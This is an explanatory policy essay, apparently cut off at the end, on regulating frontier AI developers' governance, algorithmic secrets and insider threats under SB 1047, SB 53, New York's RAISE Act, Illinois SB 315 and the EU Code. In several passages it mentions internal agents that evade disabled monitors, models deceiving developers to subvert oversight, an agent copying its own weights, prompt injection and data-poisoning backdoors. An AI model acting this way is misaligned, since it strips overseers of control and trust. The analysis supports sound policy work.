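# Regulating Governance Procedures, Algorithmic Secrets and Insider Threats at Frontier AI Developers

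## What frontier AI laws regulate

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws and proposals on the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. It usually requires a developer to test, secure and report on a model once the model passes a certain size. But some serious risks come from how a company runs itself and need not involve a model. A company may guard a valuable technique poorly, miss an employee who steals or sabotages, or drop a safety check that has become inconvenient. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether and how the law should reach these practices.

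A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten of them in the United States, and a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. Toner and Fist distinguished two meanings of "frontier" in their summary of workshops that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology helped to run in 2023. It can mean models at or beyond the current cutting edge, which moves as the field advances, or any model above a certain level of risk, which would in time include models far behind the leaders. Statutes need a definition that is easier to apply, so each law sets its own threshold.

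### What a frontier developer holds

The best-known asset is the model weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted through training, that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Together the weights make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. The research organisation RAND calls these "algorithmic insights", and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by stage. Some improve training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others are applied after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its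 behaviour. Still others make a finished model run faster or answer better. Together, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to confine than model weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers. The same training recipe may exist as code on a laptop, as an internal document and in the heads of the people who worked it out, and a short one can leak in a conversation. A stolen technique doesn't give the thief a working model at once, as stolen weights do, but the thief can use it in one generation of models after another, provided they also have the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of human-feedback training. Stealing it before its publication would have given the thief an advantage in every language model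 they went on to train.

Developers treat such knowledge as sensitive. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that disclosure "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster."

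A developer's internal systems include research code, computing clusters, monitoring tools, and models the company has not released. Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without a public release. Internal deployment is now substantial. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, more than 30,000 research and engineering agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were running at once on its internal platform, and monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of over a billion decisions. Such monitors are safety-critical because the company relies on them to catch misbehaving agents.

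Employees need access to all of this to do their jobs. Insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages material, either deliberately or through carelessness. That person may start out loyal. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery and extortion among the ways into an AI company, along with planting a job candidate.

Finally, a developer has internal governance procedures, which are its rules on who makes decisions, who reviews work and who can stop it if it is risky. These procedures may involve board committees, risk officers, internal audit and channels for reporting concerns. A developer may set out some of them in a safety framework, a published document on how it identifies and manages severe risks.

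### Models, uses and companies

A law on frontier AI can take as its object the models, the uses people make of them, or the companies that develop them.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, is the standard American example of regulation by model. Its duties applied to "covered models", defined mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold was 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute serves as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The European Union's AI Act uses the same measure with a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 FLOP.

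California's definition changed in the legislature, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* one likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, which would have included efficient models trained with less computation. Critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation. After amendments in the Assembly, a covered model had to exceed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Further training of an existing covered model also counted if it exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The cost condition made no immediate difference, because training on that scale already cost more than $100 million, but it would have exempted large models once computation became cheap enough.

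Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to shut the model down fully, write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure, and make senior staff responsible for compliance. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and could not have retaliated against employees who took concerns to the authorities. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the main penalty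 would also have been tied to the model, at up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also said it did not consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting or makes critical decisions.

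*H.B. No. 1709*, a Texas bill proposed by Capriglione in December 2024, would have imposed duties on developers, distributors and business users of AI systems that weigh heavily in a "consequential decision", one that affects a consumer's access to things like a job, insurance or medical care. Business users would have had to complete yearly impact assessments. The bill died in June 2025, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

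Ball and Ramakrishnan want AI regulation to be closer to banking regulation, where many rules depend on characteristics of the company, such as its size, than to drug regulation, where requirements apply to the individual drug. Their sample clause would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

### Trigger and substance

Every frontier AI law has two easily confused parts. The trigger determines which companies or models the law covers, and the substance is what the law then requires.

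American banks must report transactions above $10,000. The trigger for this rule is a transaction over that amount and the substance is the report, so both concern a single transaction. A legislature could keep the trigger and change the substance, so that handling even one such transaction required the whole bank to vet its tellers, appoint a compliance officer and undergo a yearly audit. Or it could keep the report and change the trigger, so that only banks above a certain size had to file. Toner and Fist mention the $10,000 rule because people split large payments into small ones to stay under the threshold. That is a defect in the trigger, and fixing it would not make the reports more useful.

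AI regulation is model-based when its trigger (what brings a company under the law), its substance (what the law requires) or both refer to properties of particular models. It is entity-based when the trigger is a property of the company and the substance covers the company's activities as a whole. A hybrid statute combines a trigger based wholly or partly on models with duties that cover the company's wider conduct. California's SB 53, which followed SB 1047 in 2025, is a hybrid. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to National Law Review. The safety framework required by the law must address internal governance practices, among other matters (Mayer Brown, 2025).

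SB 1047 was less purely model-based than its reputation suggests. A model triggered the law's duties, and most of them applied to that model, but the yearly audit had to assess the developer's internal controls, and the whistleblower clause protected employees who warned about models below the threshold. So a person could think 10^26 operations was a poor trigger and still approve of the duties, or approve of the trigger and object to the duties. Critics of "model-based" laws often don't make clear which of the two they object to.

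### Three failures that leave the models unchanged

Three hypothetical cases, all built on examples in Ball and Ramakrishnan, illustrate the gap. They show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common.

SB 1047 required developers to secure covered models, and its definition of a safety incident listed the theft of weights but not of techniques. If a developer found a way to train models at a tenth of the usual cost, the method might fit on two pages in a shared folder that several hundred employees can open. A foreign intelligence service that obtained those pages could enable its government, with its own chips and engineers, to train models as strong as the developer's. The government could then use them for cyberattacks or weapons research, without whatever safeguards the developer had built. The theft would not change the weights or test results of the developer's own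 models.

A developer might hurriedly hire an engineer with barely a background check and assign them to the team that maintains the monitors for internal AI agents. If the engineer altered the monitors to ignore one kind of action, an agent could then copy confidential files or plant flaws in the company's code without triggering an alarm. The fault would lie in the hiring and in the software around the models, even though the models themselves were unmodified. Security specialists call this kind of tampering a failure of integrity, as distinct from theft, which is a failure of confidentiality. IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues that integrity receives too little attention in AI. SB 1047 might have covered this case, but with a delay, because it counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a reportable incident but started the 72-hour reporting period only when the developer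 learned of it.

In the last case, a developer removes one of its own safety checks. It has a risk officer who can halt any launch and take objections straight to the board. A competitor is about to release something better, so the chief executive moves the officer to another job, leaves the post empty and tells nobody outside the company. When staff next find a dangerous capability, the only people who can stop the launch are the ones who most want it to go ahead. The harm may come months later, or never. Testing the company's models would not reveal the change, because the models are the same as before. SB 1047 would have required the developer to publish material changes to its safety protocol within 30days, though it could redact trade secrets, so removing a check from the protocol would normally have left a public trace. The bill had no such rule for a check that existed only in the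 company's other internal policies.

### Four views on what to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the largest developers as companies, with duties covering all their risky activities. Supporters of hybrid statutes would keep a model-based trigger but attach company-wide duties to it. Others would rely on companies' voluntary commitments and existing law, such as trade secret and employment law. Some want the government to set security standards for frontier developers and inspect for compliance, drawing on regimes like those RAND has examined in the nuclear and chemical industries.

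## The case for regulating the company

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan in July 2025. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, worked on it before serving as a White House adviser on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They call their ideas exploratory and say they may disagree with each other about exactly what the law should require.

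Their argument about substance has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some serious risks of frontier AI development do not come from the properties of the developer's models.
2. Rules that concern only those models cannot reach such risks.
3. The risks arise from the company's own practices, such as how it guards techniques, vets staff and organises internal checks, and the company is in a position to manage them.
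4. A law on frontier AI should be able to reach the serious risks of developing it.
5. Therefore, the law should place duties on the company that cover its risky activities as a whole.

They leave premise 4 unstated, but the conclusion needs it.

Premise 1 needs a qualification, because models are involved in both cases. A stolen training method does harm only once somebody trains a model with it, and a disabled monitor matters only because there is an AI agent to watch. But the harm would still follow even if the developer's own models passed every test, which is enough for the argument.

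Premise 2 is true almost by definition, but few laws are as narrow as the ones it describes. Even SB 1047 included an audit of internal controls. "Handling a model" can also be read broadly. If a law required developers to keep their largest models under control during internal use, an engineer who disabled the monitors on those models could put the company in breach. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that rules on how a developer handles its models would address none of their three failures. That seems right for the stolen method and the removed risk officer, but too strong for the disabled monitors.

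Premise 3 is hard to dispute, since the company decides whom to hire, who can open which folder and whether a risk officer keeps their job. But that doesn't mean a law would make the company decide these things well.

Regulating dangerous algorithms directly, rather than the company, would require lawmakers to describe in advance what makes an algorithm dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this description might reveal valuable secrets to foreign adversaries. A general duty on the company to protect its secrets avoids publishing such a description, although someone inside the company still has to decide which secrets matter.

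### Risks from combinations

A model's properties may matter a great deal without fully determining how dangerous it is. In one example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, a developer has a very capable autonomous agent with no knowledge of dangerous, non-public biology, and a much weaker model that has this knowledge. Each might look acceptable when tested alone, because the agent lacks the knowledge and the weaker model lacks the skill to act on it. If the agent can query the weaker model, the two may be able to do together what neither could do alone. A law that required tests only above a compute threshold might never cover the weaker model.

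The same problem arises when a developer runs dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, each working on part of a task. Each may have taken little computation to train, but the group could still be as dangerous as one large model. A developer might also use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. The risk would then depend partly on the trading strategy, the other software involved and the staff in charge.

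Faults can also spread inside a company. A developer might use a model with undetected bad aims to train its successors, or to watch for insider threats. An insider might gain control of the process for detecting worrying behaviour in models, which would compromise the check on every later model.

These examples support company-wide duties less strongly than the stolen method does, because a legislature could respond by regulating AI *systems*. It could require a developer to test the agent together with everything the agent can reach, which would catch the pair of models. But the tester would first have to find out which of the company's models can communicate and who is allowed to connect them. Those are facts about the company's access rules, so testing systems properly requires some of the information that a company-wide regime would collect.

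Researchers also disagree about whether safety is a property of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say it is not, and a reply in which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe says it sometimes is. Ball and Ramakrishnan's case holds either way, because it requires only that some risks lie outside the model.

### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan give two reasons for preferring the banking model of regulation to the pharmaceutical one. Financial products change quickly and vary between firms, whereas drug development is slow and changes little from year to year. Banks also provide their services continuously, so a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Once a manufacturer has shipped a pill, little that the firm does will usually make that pill more dangerous.

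An AI assistant that runs on its developer's servers resembles a bank account in these respects. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball notes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. Users also find new prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and outsiders plant text on web pages to trick an agent into revealing private data. An attacker may also have hidden malicious examples in the training data that make the model misbehave when it later encounters a particular signal. A product with hundreds of millions of users could become unsafe without the release of a new model, either through one of these attacks or because the developer stopped watching for them.

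The analogy fits badly once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run a copy, and the developer can't recall it or repair its safeguards. Ball acknowledges that developers of such models often cannot monitor how people use them. An open-weight model is in this respect more like the shipped pill, so checking it before release is more important. The developer's secrets, staff and internal checks still matter, but the argument from continuous service doesn't apply.

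The two kinds of industry also overlap in how they are regulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan say in a note that consumer protection law regulates certain financial products directly, alongside the rules on firms. Product regulation often covers the producer too. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies. A nuclear developer likewise needs permission both to build a reactor and to operate it. These examples support a mixture of rules on products and rules on companies, which is compatible with the Carnegie paper's proposal to reduce the role of model-based rules without abolishing them.

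There is decent evidence that supervising banks as companies is useful. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a presentation at a conference on bank regulation, summarises research in which supervisors typically identified troubled banks before they failed. Examinations made banks recognise losses sooner, and enforcement actions restrained risk-taking and payouts to shareholders. Early intervention also reduced the cost to the federal deposit insurer, although it tightened credit. Supervisors' ratings partly reflected public data, but examiners added information that outsiders lacked, and they learned more by visiting in person.

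The finding about non-public information is the most relevant to AI, because outsiders can't see most of the practices at issue. The rest applies less easily, because bank examiners can count bad loans and compare a bank with a long record of earlier failures. Supervisors of frontier AI would have only a handful of companies and no comparable record, so they would find it much harder to tell whether a developer was well run or just lucky.

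Speed is also a problem. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), which studies financial stability, finds that bank examinations are labour-intensive and rigid by design, which makes them less effective when conditions change quickly. It recommends adding automated checks and continuous monitoring, and keeping full examinations for the higher risks. Rapid change is the main reason for preferring the banking model, so an AI supervisor that copied the traditional bank examination would adopt the part of that model least suited to its work.

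### From disclosure to inspection

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without choosing among them. The lightest would require a developer to report on its riskiest activities, including training, safety testing, high-stakes internal deployments and insider threat monitoring, and to disclose when a dangerous capability had plausibly emerged. A stricter law could require a written protocol for managing risks. An even stricter one could regulate how the company is organised, for example by requiring it to appoint a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or to bring in independent safety auditors before especially risky decisions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) have since proposed outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices.

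The strictest option is oversight like that of nuclear power, where each site needs a licence, inspection is continuous, and staff go through security clearance and formal training. The Carnegie paper supports outright only some form of meaningful disclosure. A person could therefore accept its whole argument and favour anything from a yearly report to permanent inspectors, which differ enormously in cost.

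Regulating the company has its clearest practical advantage in disclosure. Suppose a developer takes an existing model, trains it a little further, connects it to a tool for running code and gives it more time to reason. If the law requires a report on every "new model", someone must decide whether the result counts as new. A definition that covers every small adjustment would create constant paperwork, but a looser one could miss an important change.

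Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals instead. In each report, the company would state whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. The next report would cover the upgraded system whatever the company called it. Between reports, the company would also disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm.

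They treat model specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave, in the same way. The law would require the company to keep an up-to-date specification for everything it offers to the public. The company could write one document for all its models or several for different ones, and no legal consequence would depend on where one model ends and the next begins.

The scheduled report avoids the definition, but the duty to disclose major decisions avoids it only in part, because somebody still has to judge which gains are "substantial". Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that capabilities would remain difficult to detect and measure, but attribute this to the subject rather than to the law's wording.

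Ball ran into the same difficulty when he drafted a federal bill a few months later. His *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would make developers explain how they decide that a model is "substantially modified" and needs fresh evaluation. It would also let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, define the term further. This is an improvement, because developers and the agency can probably revise a definition faster than a legislature can, but they would still have to decide what counts as a substantial modification.

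### Three failures under three laws

The argument is easier to assess with the failures run through three simplified laws, all invented for the purpose.

The *model-only law* applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must test the model before release, secure its weights and report incidents involving it.

The *hybrid law* has the same trigger and also requires the company to take reasonable care in protecting valuable unpublished techniques, to vet and supervise staff who can alter safety-critical systems, and to notify a regulator before it removes an internal safety check.

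The *company law* contains the same three company duties, but applies to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

Suppose that the developer is above both thresholds.

| Failure | Model-only law | Hybrid law | Company law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign spy copies a poorly guarded training method | No breach: the weights are still secure | Breach of the duty to take care of techniques | Same breach |
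| A barely vetted engineer alters the monitors on internal agents | No breach, unless the law also covers control of models in internal use | Breach of the duty to vet and supervise staff | Same breach |
| The chief executive quietly removes the risk officer | No breach: the required tests still take place | Breach of the duty to notify the regulator | Same breach |

The company breaches its duty through careless protection or vetting. Theft or sabotage alone is not a breach, so a careful developer could lose a secret to a determined spy and still have obeyed the law.

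The hybrid law and the company law give the same results because they contain the same company duties. So the three failures are a reason to put such duties in the law, but they don't show whether a model or a company's spending should trigger them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and say that a hybrid statute would secure many of the benefits they want and could be a sensible intermediate step. They object to its trigger on other grounds, mainly that training compute has become a poorer guide to capability since the arrival of OpenAI's o1 and other models that reason at length before they answer.

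The trigger matters for a company that is above one threshold and below the other. A developer might spend $2 billion on experiments before it trains any model above 10^26 operations. If a spy copied its best method during that period, only the company law would apply. In *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional newsletter post that introduced his bill, Ball cites Safe Superintelligence as a real company of roughly this type, since it spends heavily on research and plans to release no product until it reaches superintelligence. Conversely, a developer might train a model above 10^26 operations on a total budget of less than $1 billion, and then only the hybrid law would impose the company duties.

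The bill is a useful check because one of the paper's authors wrote it. It requires developers that have spent $1 billion on frontier AI research over three years to publish a safety and security framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights and "sensitive artifacts". A document that contains a training method might count as a sensitive artifact, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. Its list of critical safety incidents includes the theft of unreleased weights but not the theft of techniques.

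Ball's bill handles the case of the engineer who alters the monitors only slightly better. It requires the framework to cover the origin of code, the handling of artifacts and the risks of internal use, including ways around oversight. A good framework on these points might well expose the tampering. But the bill never mentions vetting or insider threats, although the Carnegie paper had used exactly this kind of tampering to argue for regulating companies.

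The bill handles the removal of a risk officer better than it handles the other failures. A framework would have to name who is responsible for what, separate the people who evaluate models from those who build products, and explain how concerns reach senior leaders and the board. If a framework named a risk officer and the developer then left the post empty, the published account would be wrong. A breach of the bill's disclosure duties would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the FTC could pursue. But the bill would not require any developer to create such a post.

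A law can have a company trigger and still leave out some of the practices that motivated it. The gaps here follow partly from Ball's general approach. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that detailed government rules on how to reduce frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved, and that developers should choose their own measures and disclose them to the public. In the Carnegie paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan write that it is not obvious how, if at all, to regulate governance procedures, algorithmic secrets and the detection of insider threats. They argue only that the structure of the law should not rule these subjects out.

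### Ball's private supervisors and the critics

After he left the White House, Ball discussed the paper on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said it proposed no policies and that he had set out only to design a more convenient threshold. Working on it had persuaded him that overseeing frontier AI would be more like supervising a bank than approving a drug.

He was particularly interested in a tool that American bank supervisors call a "matter requiring attention". An examiner sees something that breaks no rule but could get worse, tells the bank, and checks again some months later. The same tool would suit many of the practices in question. If an examiner noticed that several hundred employees could open a folder of training methods, they could raise it before anything went wrong, and no statute would have to specify how many employees should have access.

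But Ball does not want a central government regulator to do this work. He told 80,000 Hours that groups whose jobs AI threatens, such as teachers' unions, would try to use such a regulator for their own purposes. He prefers several private supervisors that the government would charter and occasionally audit. In his earlier paper on private governance, joining such a scheme would be voluntary, and developers that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

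Evidence from banking gives less support to a voluntary scheme. The research on bank supervision covers public officials who can restrict a bank's payouts, and it found that stricter supervision led to more and faster closures. An AI developer could decline to join a voluntary scheme, and the developers with the weakest practices would have the most reason to decline. Protection from lawsuits might persuade them to join, but the bank studies did not test that mechanism.

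Most published criticism relevant to the paper addresses its themes rather than replying to it directly. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had already taken a different position on what should trigger regulation. In comments on a draft report about AI policy in California, LawAI preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer, at least for the time being. It conceded that any fixed number would become obsolete and wanted the definitions to be easy to update. This position is compatible with broad duties on the company, so it doesn't counter the paper's argument about what regulation should require.

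*More on SB 53*, from the newsletter *Out of Control*, predicts that the internal reporting duties in California's law will lead companies to protect themselves on paper and tick boxes without improving their safety practices. Its remedies include keeping lawyers' communications confidential and sending most reports to a board committee instead of the full board. The objection applies to any law that regulates internal procedures, and it becomes stronger as the required procedures become more detailed.

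Some legislators were moving towards company-based triggers at about the same time. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added an annual revenue test to the compute threshold in SB 53, to spare smaller startups. The Carnegie paper came out that same month, so it is unlikely to have caused the change. Michigan's House Bill 4668 goes further and has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it instead sets minimum spending levels of $100 million over the past year and $5 million on any one model.

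### When dangerous capabilities spread

A law that covers only the largest developers would miss dangerous models built by anyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan find this objection more worrying than the objection that companies could restructure to evade the law. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, rules for a few large companies would not be enough.

They reply that such rules would still be necessary. The most advanced models may pose risks that weaker ones do not, such as deceiving their developers in sophisticated ways during training. They may also make familiar risks worse, since a more capable agent could do more of the work of building a weapon. Somebody would also still need to find out what the newest systems can do.

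The reply is sound but limited. A government would have reason to watch the leading companies even if dangerous models were widespread. The proposed duty on developers to guard their techniques would also slow the spread a little, because competitors and foreign governments would have less to copy. It would not affect techniques that others discover themselves or that a developer chooses to publish.

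Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the remaining danger. If only a manageable number of smaller firms built the risky systems, a second set of company rules might cover them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay manageable. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail anyway without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending heavily to make critical infrastructure resistant to AI-assisted attacks. Those defences would probably rely on frontier models, and therefore on the companies that build them.

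## The case for model-based triggers with company duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan call a hybrid statute a possible intermediate step, but a supporter can make a stronger case. Three American states have already passed such laws, and a developer can work out in advance whether they apply to it. Besides model testing, the laws cover who can access the weights, how the company uses its models internally and who makes sure that staff follow the safety rules. On this view, a legislature that wants better vetting or better-protected techniques should add those requirements to its existing laws instead of designing a new kind of law.

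The first two points hold up well. The third depends on the wording of the laws, which is narrower than their headings suggest.

### Three states, one template

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Long passages of the three laws are identical. DLA Piper (2026) finds SB 315 very similar to the other two apart from its audit provisions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model.

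All three define a frontier developer by the computation it uses to train a model. They place most of the company duties on a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The trigger therefore combines a model's training computation with the company's revenue. A developer knows both because it has to plan its training runs and keep accounts. Spending on advanced AI research, the trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, is harder to establish because someone must decide which salaries and experiments count.

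The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The department must consider whether a company can know before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These considerations do not establish whether the numerical thresholds cover the right companies.

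The state laws also cover one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples against model-based rules, in which a capable agent consults a weaker model with dangerous biological knowledge. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without human oversight or escapes control. The definition includes harm that a frontier model causes together with other software if the frontier model materially contributed, as the agent in the example would. If the agent itself is above the threshold, its developer would therefore have to manage the risk from the pair.

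### What California requires

A large frontier developer in California must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, several of which concern the company's own conduct.

The seventh subject is cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The framework must therefore address an employee who copies the weights to a personal drive as well as a foreign hacker. But the item covers only weights, not the code, documents and know-how behind them.

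The ninth subject is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", where "these processes" are the other subjects in the framework. A company must therefore explain who makes sure that it tests its models and secures its weights, but it does not need any particular committee or officer. The requirement does not cover checks that serve other purposes.

The tenth is catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The fourth requires the developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. SB 53 thus treats extensive internal use as requiring its own review, even if the company never releases the model to the public.

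Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. This is close to the scheduled reporting that Ball and Ramakrishnan want. Its weakness is that it covers only the assessments a developer makes, so a developer that seldom assesses its internal use has little to summarise.

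The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish a compliant framework, fails to send a summary or breaks its own framework. Each penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and much less for the largest developers.

The important offence here is a developer's failure to follow its own framework, because it makes the company's description of its practices enforceable. Suppose a chief executive quietly moves the risk officer to another job. If the framework names that officer as the person who can halt a launch, the developer is in breach as soon as it stops following the document. If the framework says only that "senior leadership" will review risks, the developer may have broken nothing. SB 53 requires companies to keep their promises but leaves the content largely to them, which gives their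 lawyers a reason to promise little. The law does set a low minimum, since a framework that omitted internal governance altogether would not comply.

The badly vetted engineer who alters the monitors is a harder case. A thorough framework would explain who can change the monitors and who reviews the changes, because a disabled monitor is an obvious way for a model to escape oversight. But the text only mentions models that circumvent oversight, not people who do. Similarly, a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can be a reportable "critical safety incident", but an employee who subverts the same monitoring is not one unless serious harm follows.

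SB 53's definition of an incident has a larger gap, because unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an insider stole the weights of a company's best model, this part of the definition would not require a report until somebody was hurt. The failed SB 1047 had listed the theft of weights as an incident in itself. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's wording.

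### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the same ten subjects as California's. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them. A court might read New York's wording as demanding more, and that wording would at least make a vague description harder to defend.

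New York also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, to run the law. Developers need the office's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its costs. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A repeated violation carries a penalty of up to $3 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

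The office can make rules, and it may consider requiring further reports or publications that would help safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to ask developers how they vet staff or guard their techniques, without waiting for the legislature. It is less clear whether it could order them to do either better. New York has put AI developers under its bank supervisor, but the law gives the office no express power to inspect them, although inspections are what make bank supervision informative.

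Illinois comes closer to an examination, but a private firm carries it out. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on site and may restrict note-taking.

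The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls in detail. That assessment must cover how the company designates and empowers the senior people responsible for carrying out its duties. Of the state provisions, this one applies most directly to the missing risk officer. An auditor who asked who had the power to stop a launch would discover the vacancy, though perhaps up to a year after the chief executive had removed the officer.

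Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That description is fair within limits, because the auditor mainly checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework required. If the framework calls for only superficial background checks and the company performs them, an auditor could report full compliance. The auditor can criticize the company's internal controls when assessing them, but the statute sets no standard for how good they must be.

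The state also sees less than the auditor. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state gets the redacted version too. Officials could therefore learn that there is a problem with the security of the weights without learning what it is.

There is no evidence yet about how these audits work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* gives January 1, 2027 as the start date for most of the Illinois law, with only the audit delayed to 2028. But the enrolled text also delays the framework duty to January 1, 2028, and the 2027 date applies to a requirement to file ownership and contact details. Of the three framework duties, only California's is in force as of December 2026, so neither New York nor Illinois can yet have penalised a developer for breaking its framework.

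### Europe's more detailed code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed company duties of any instrument here, and its trigger is a property of the model. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of models that the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

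The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The underlying duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information or access to a model, or by recalling the model. Signing the Code therefore carries more weight than making an ordinary corporate pledge, because the signatory has chosen the Code as its way of meeting a binding law.

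Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" specifying the attackers its defences must withstand. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups with roughly the resources of ten experienced professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. Insiders include disgruntled employees, senior managers and planted spies. The definition also covers AI systems with access to sensitive resources, so an internal agent that tries to copy its own weights is an insider threat.

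The signatory then has to achieve a list of objectives, each with a specified measure:

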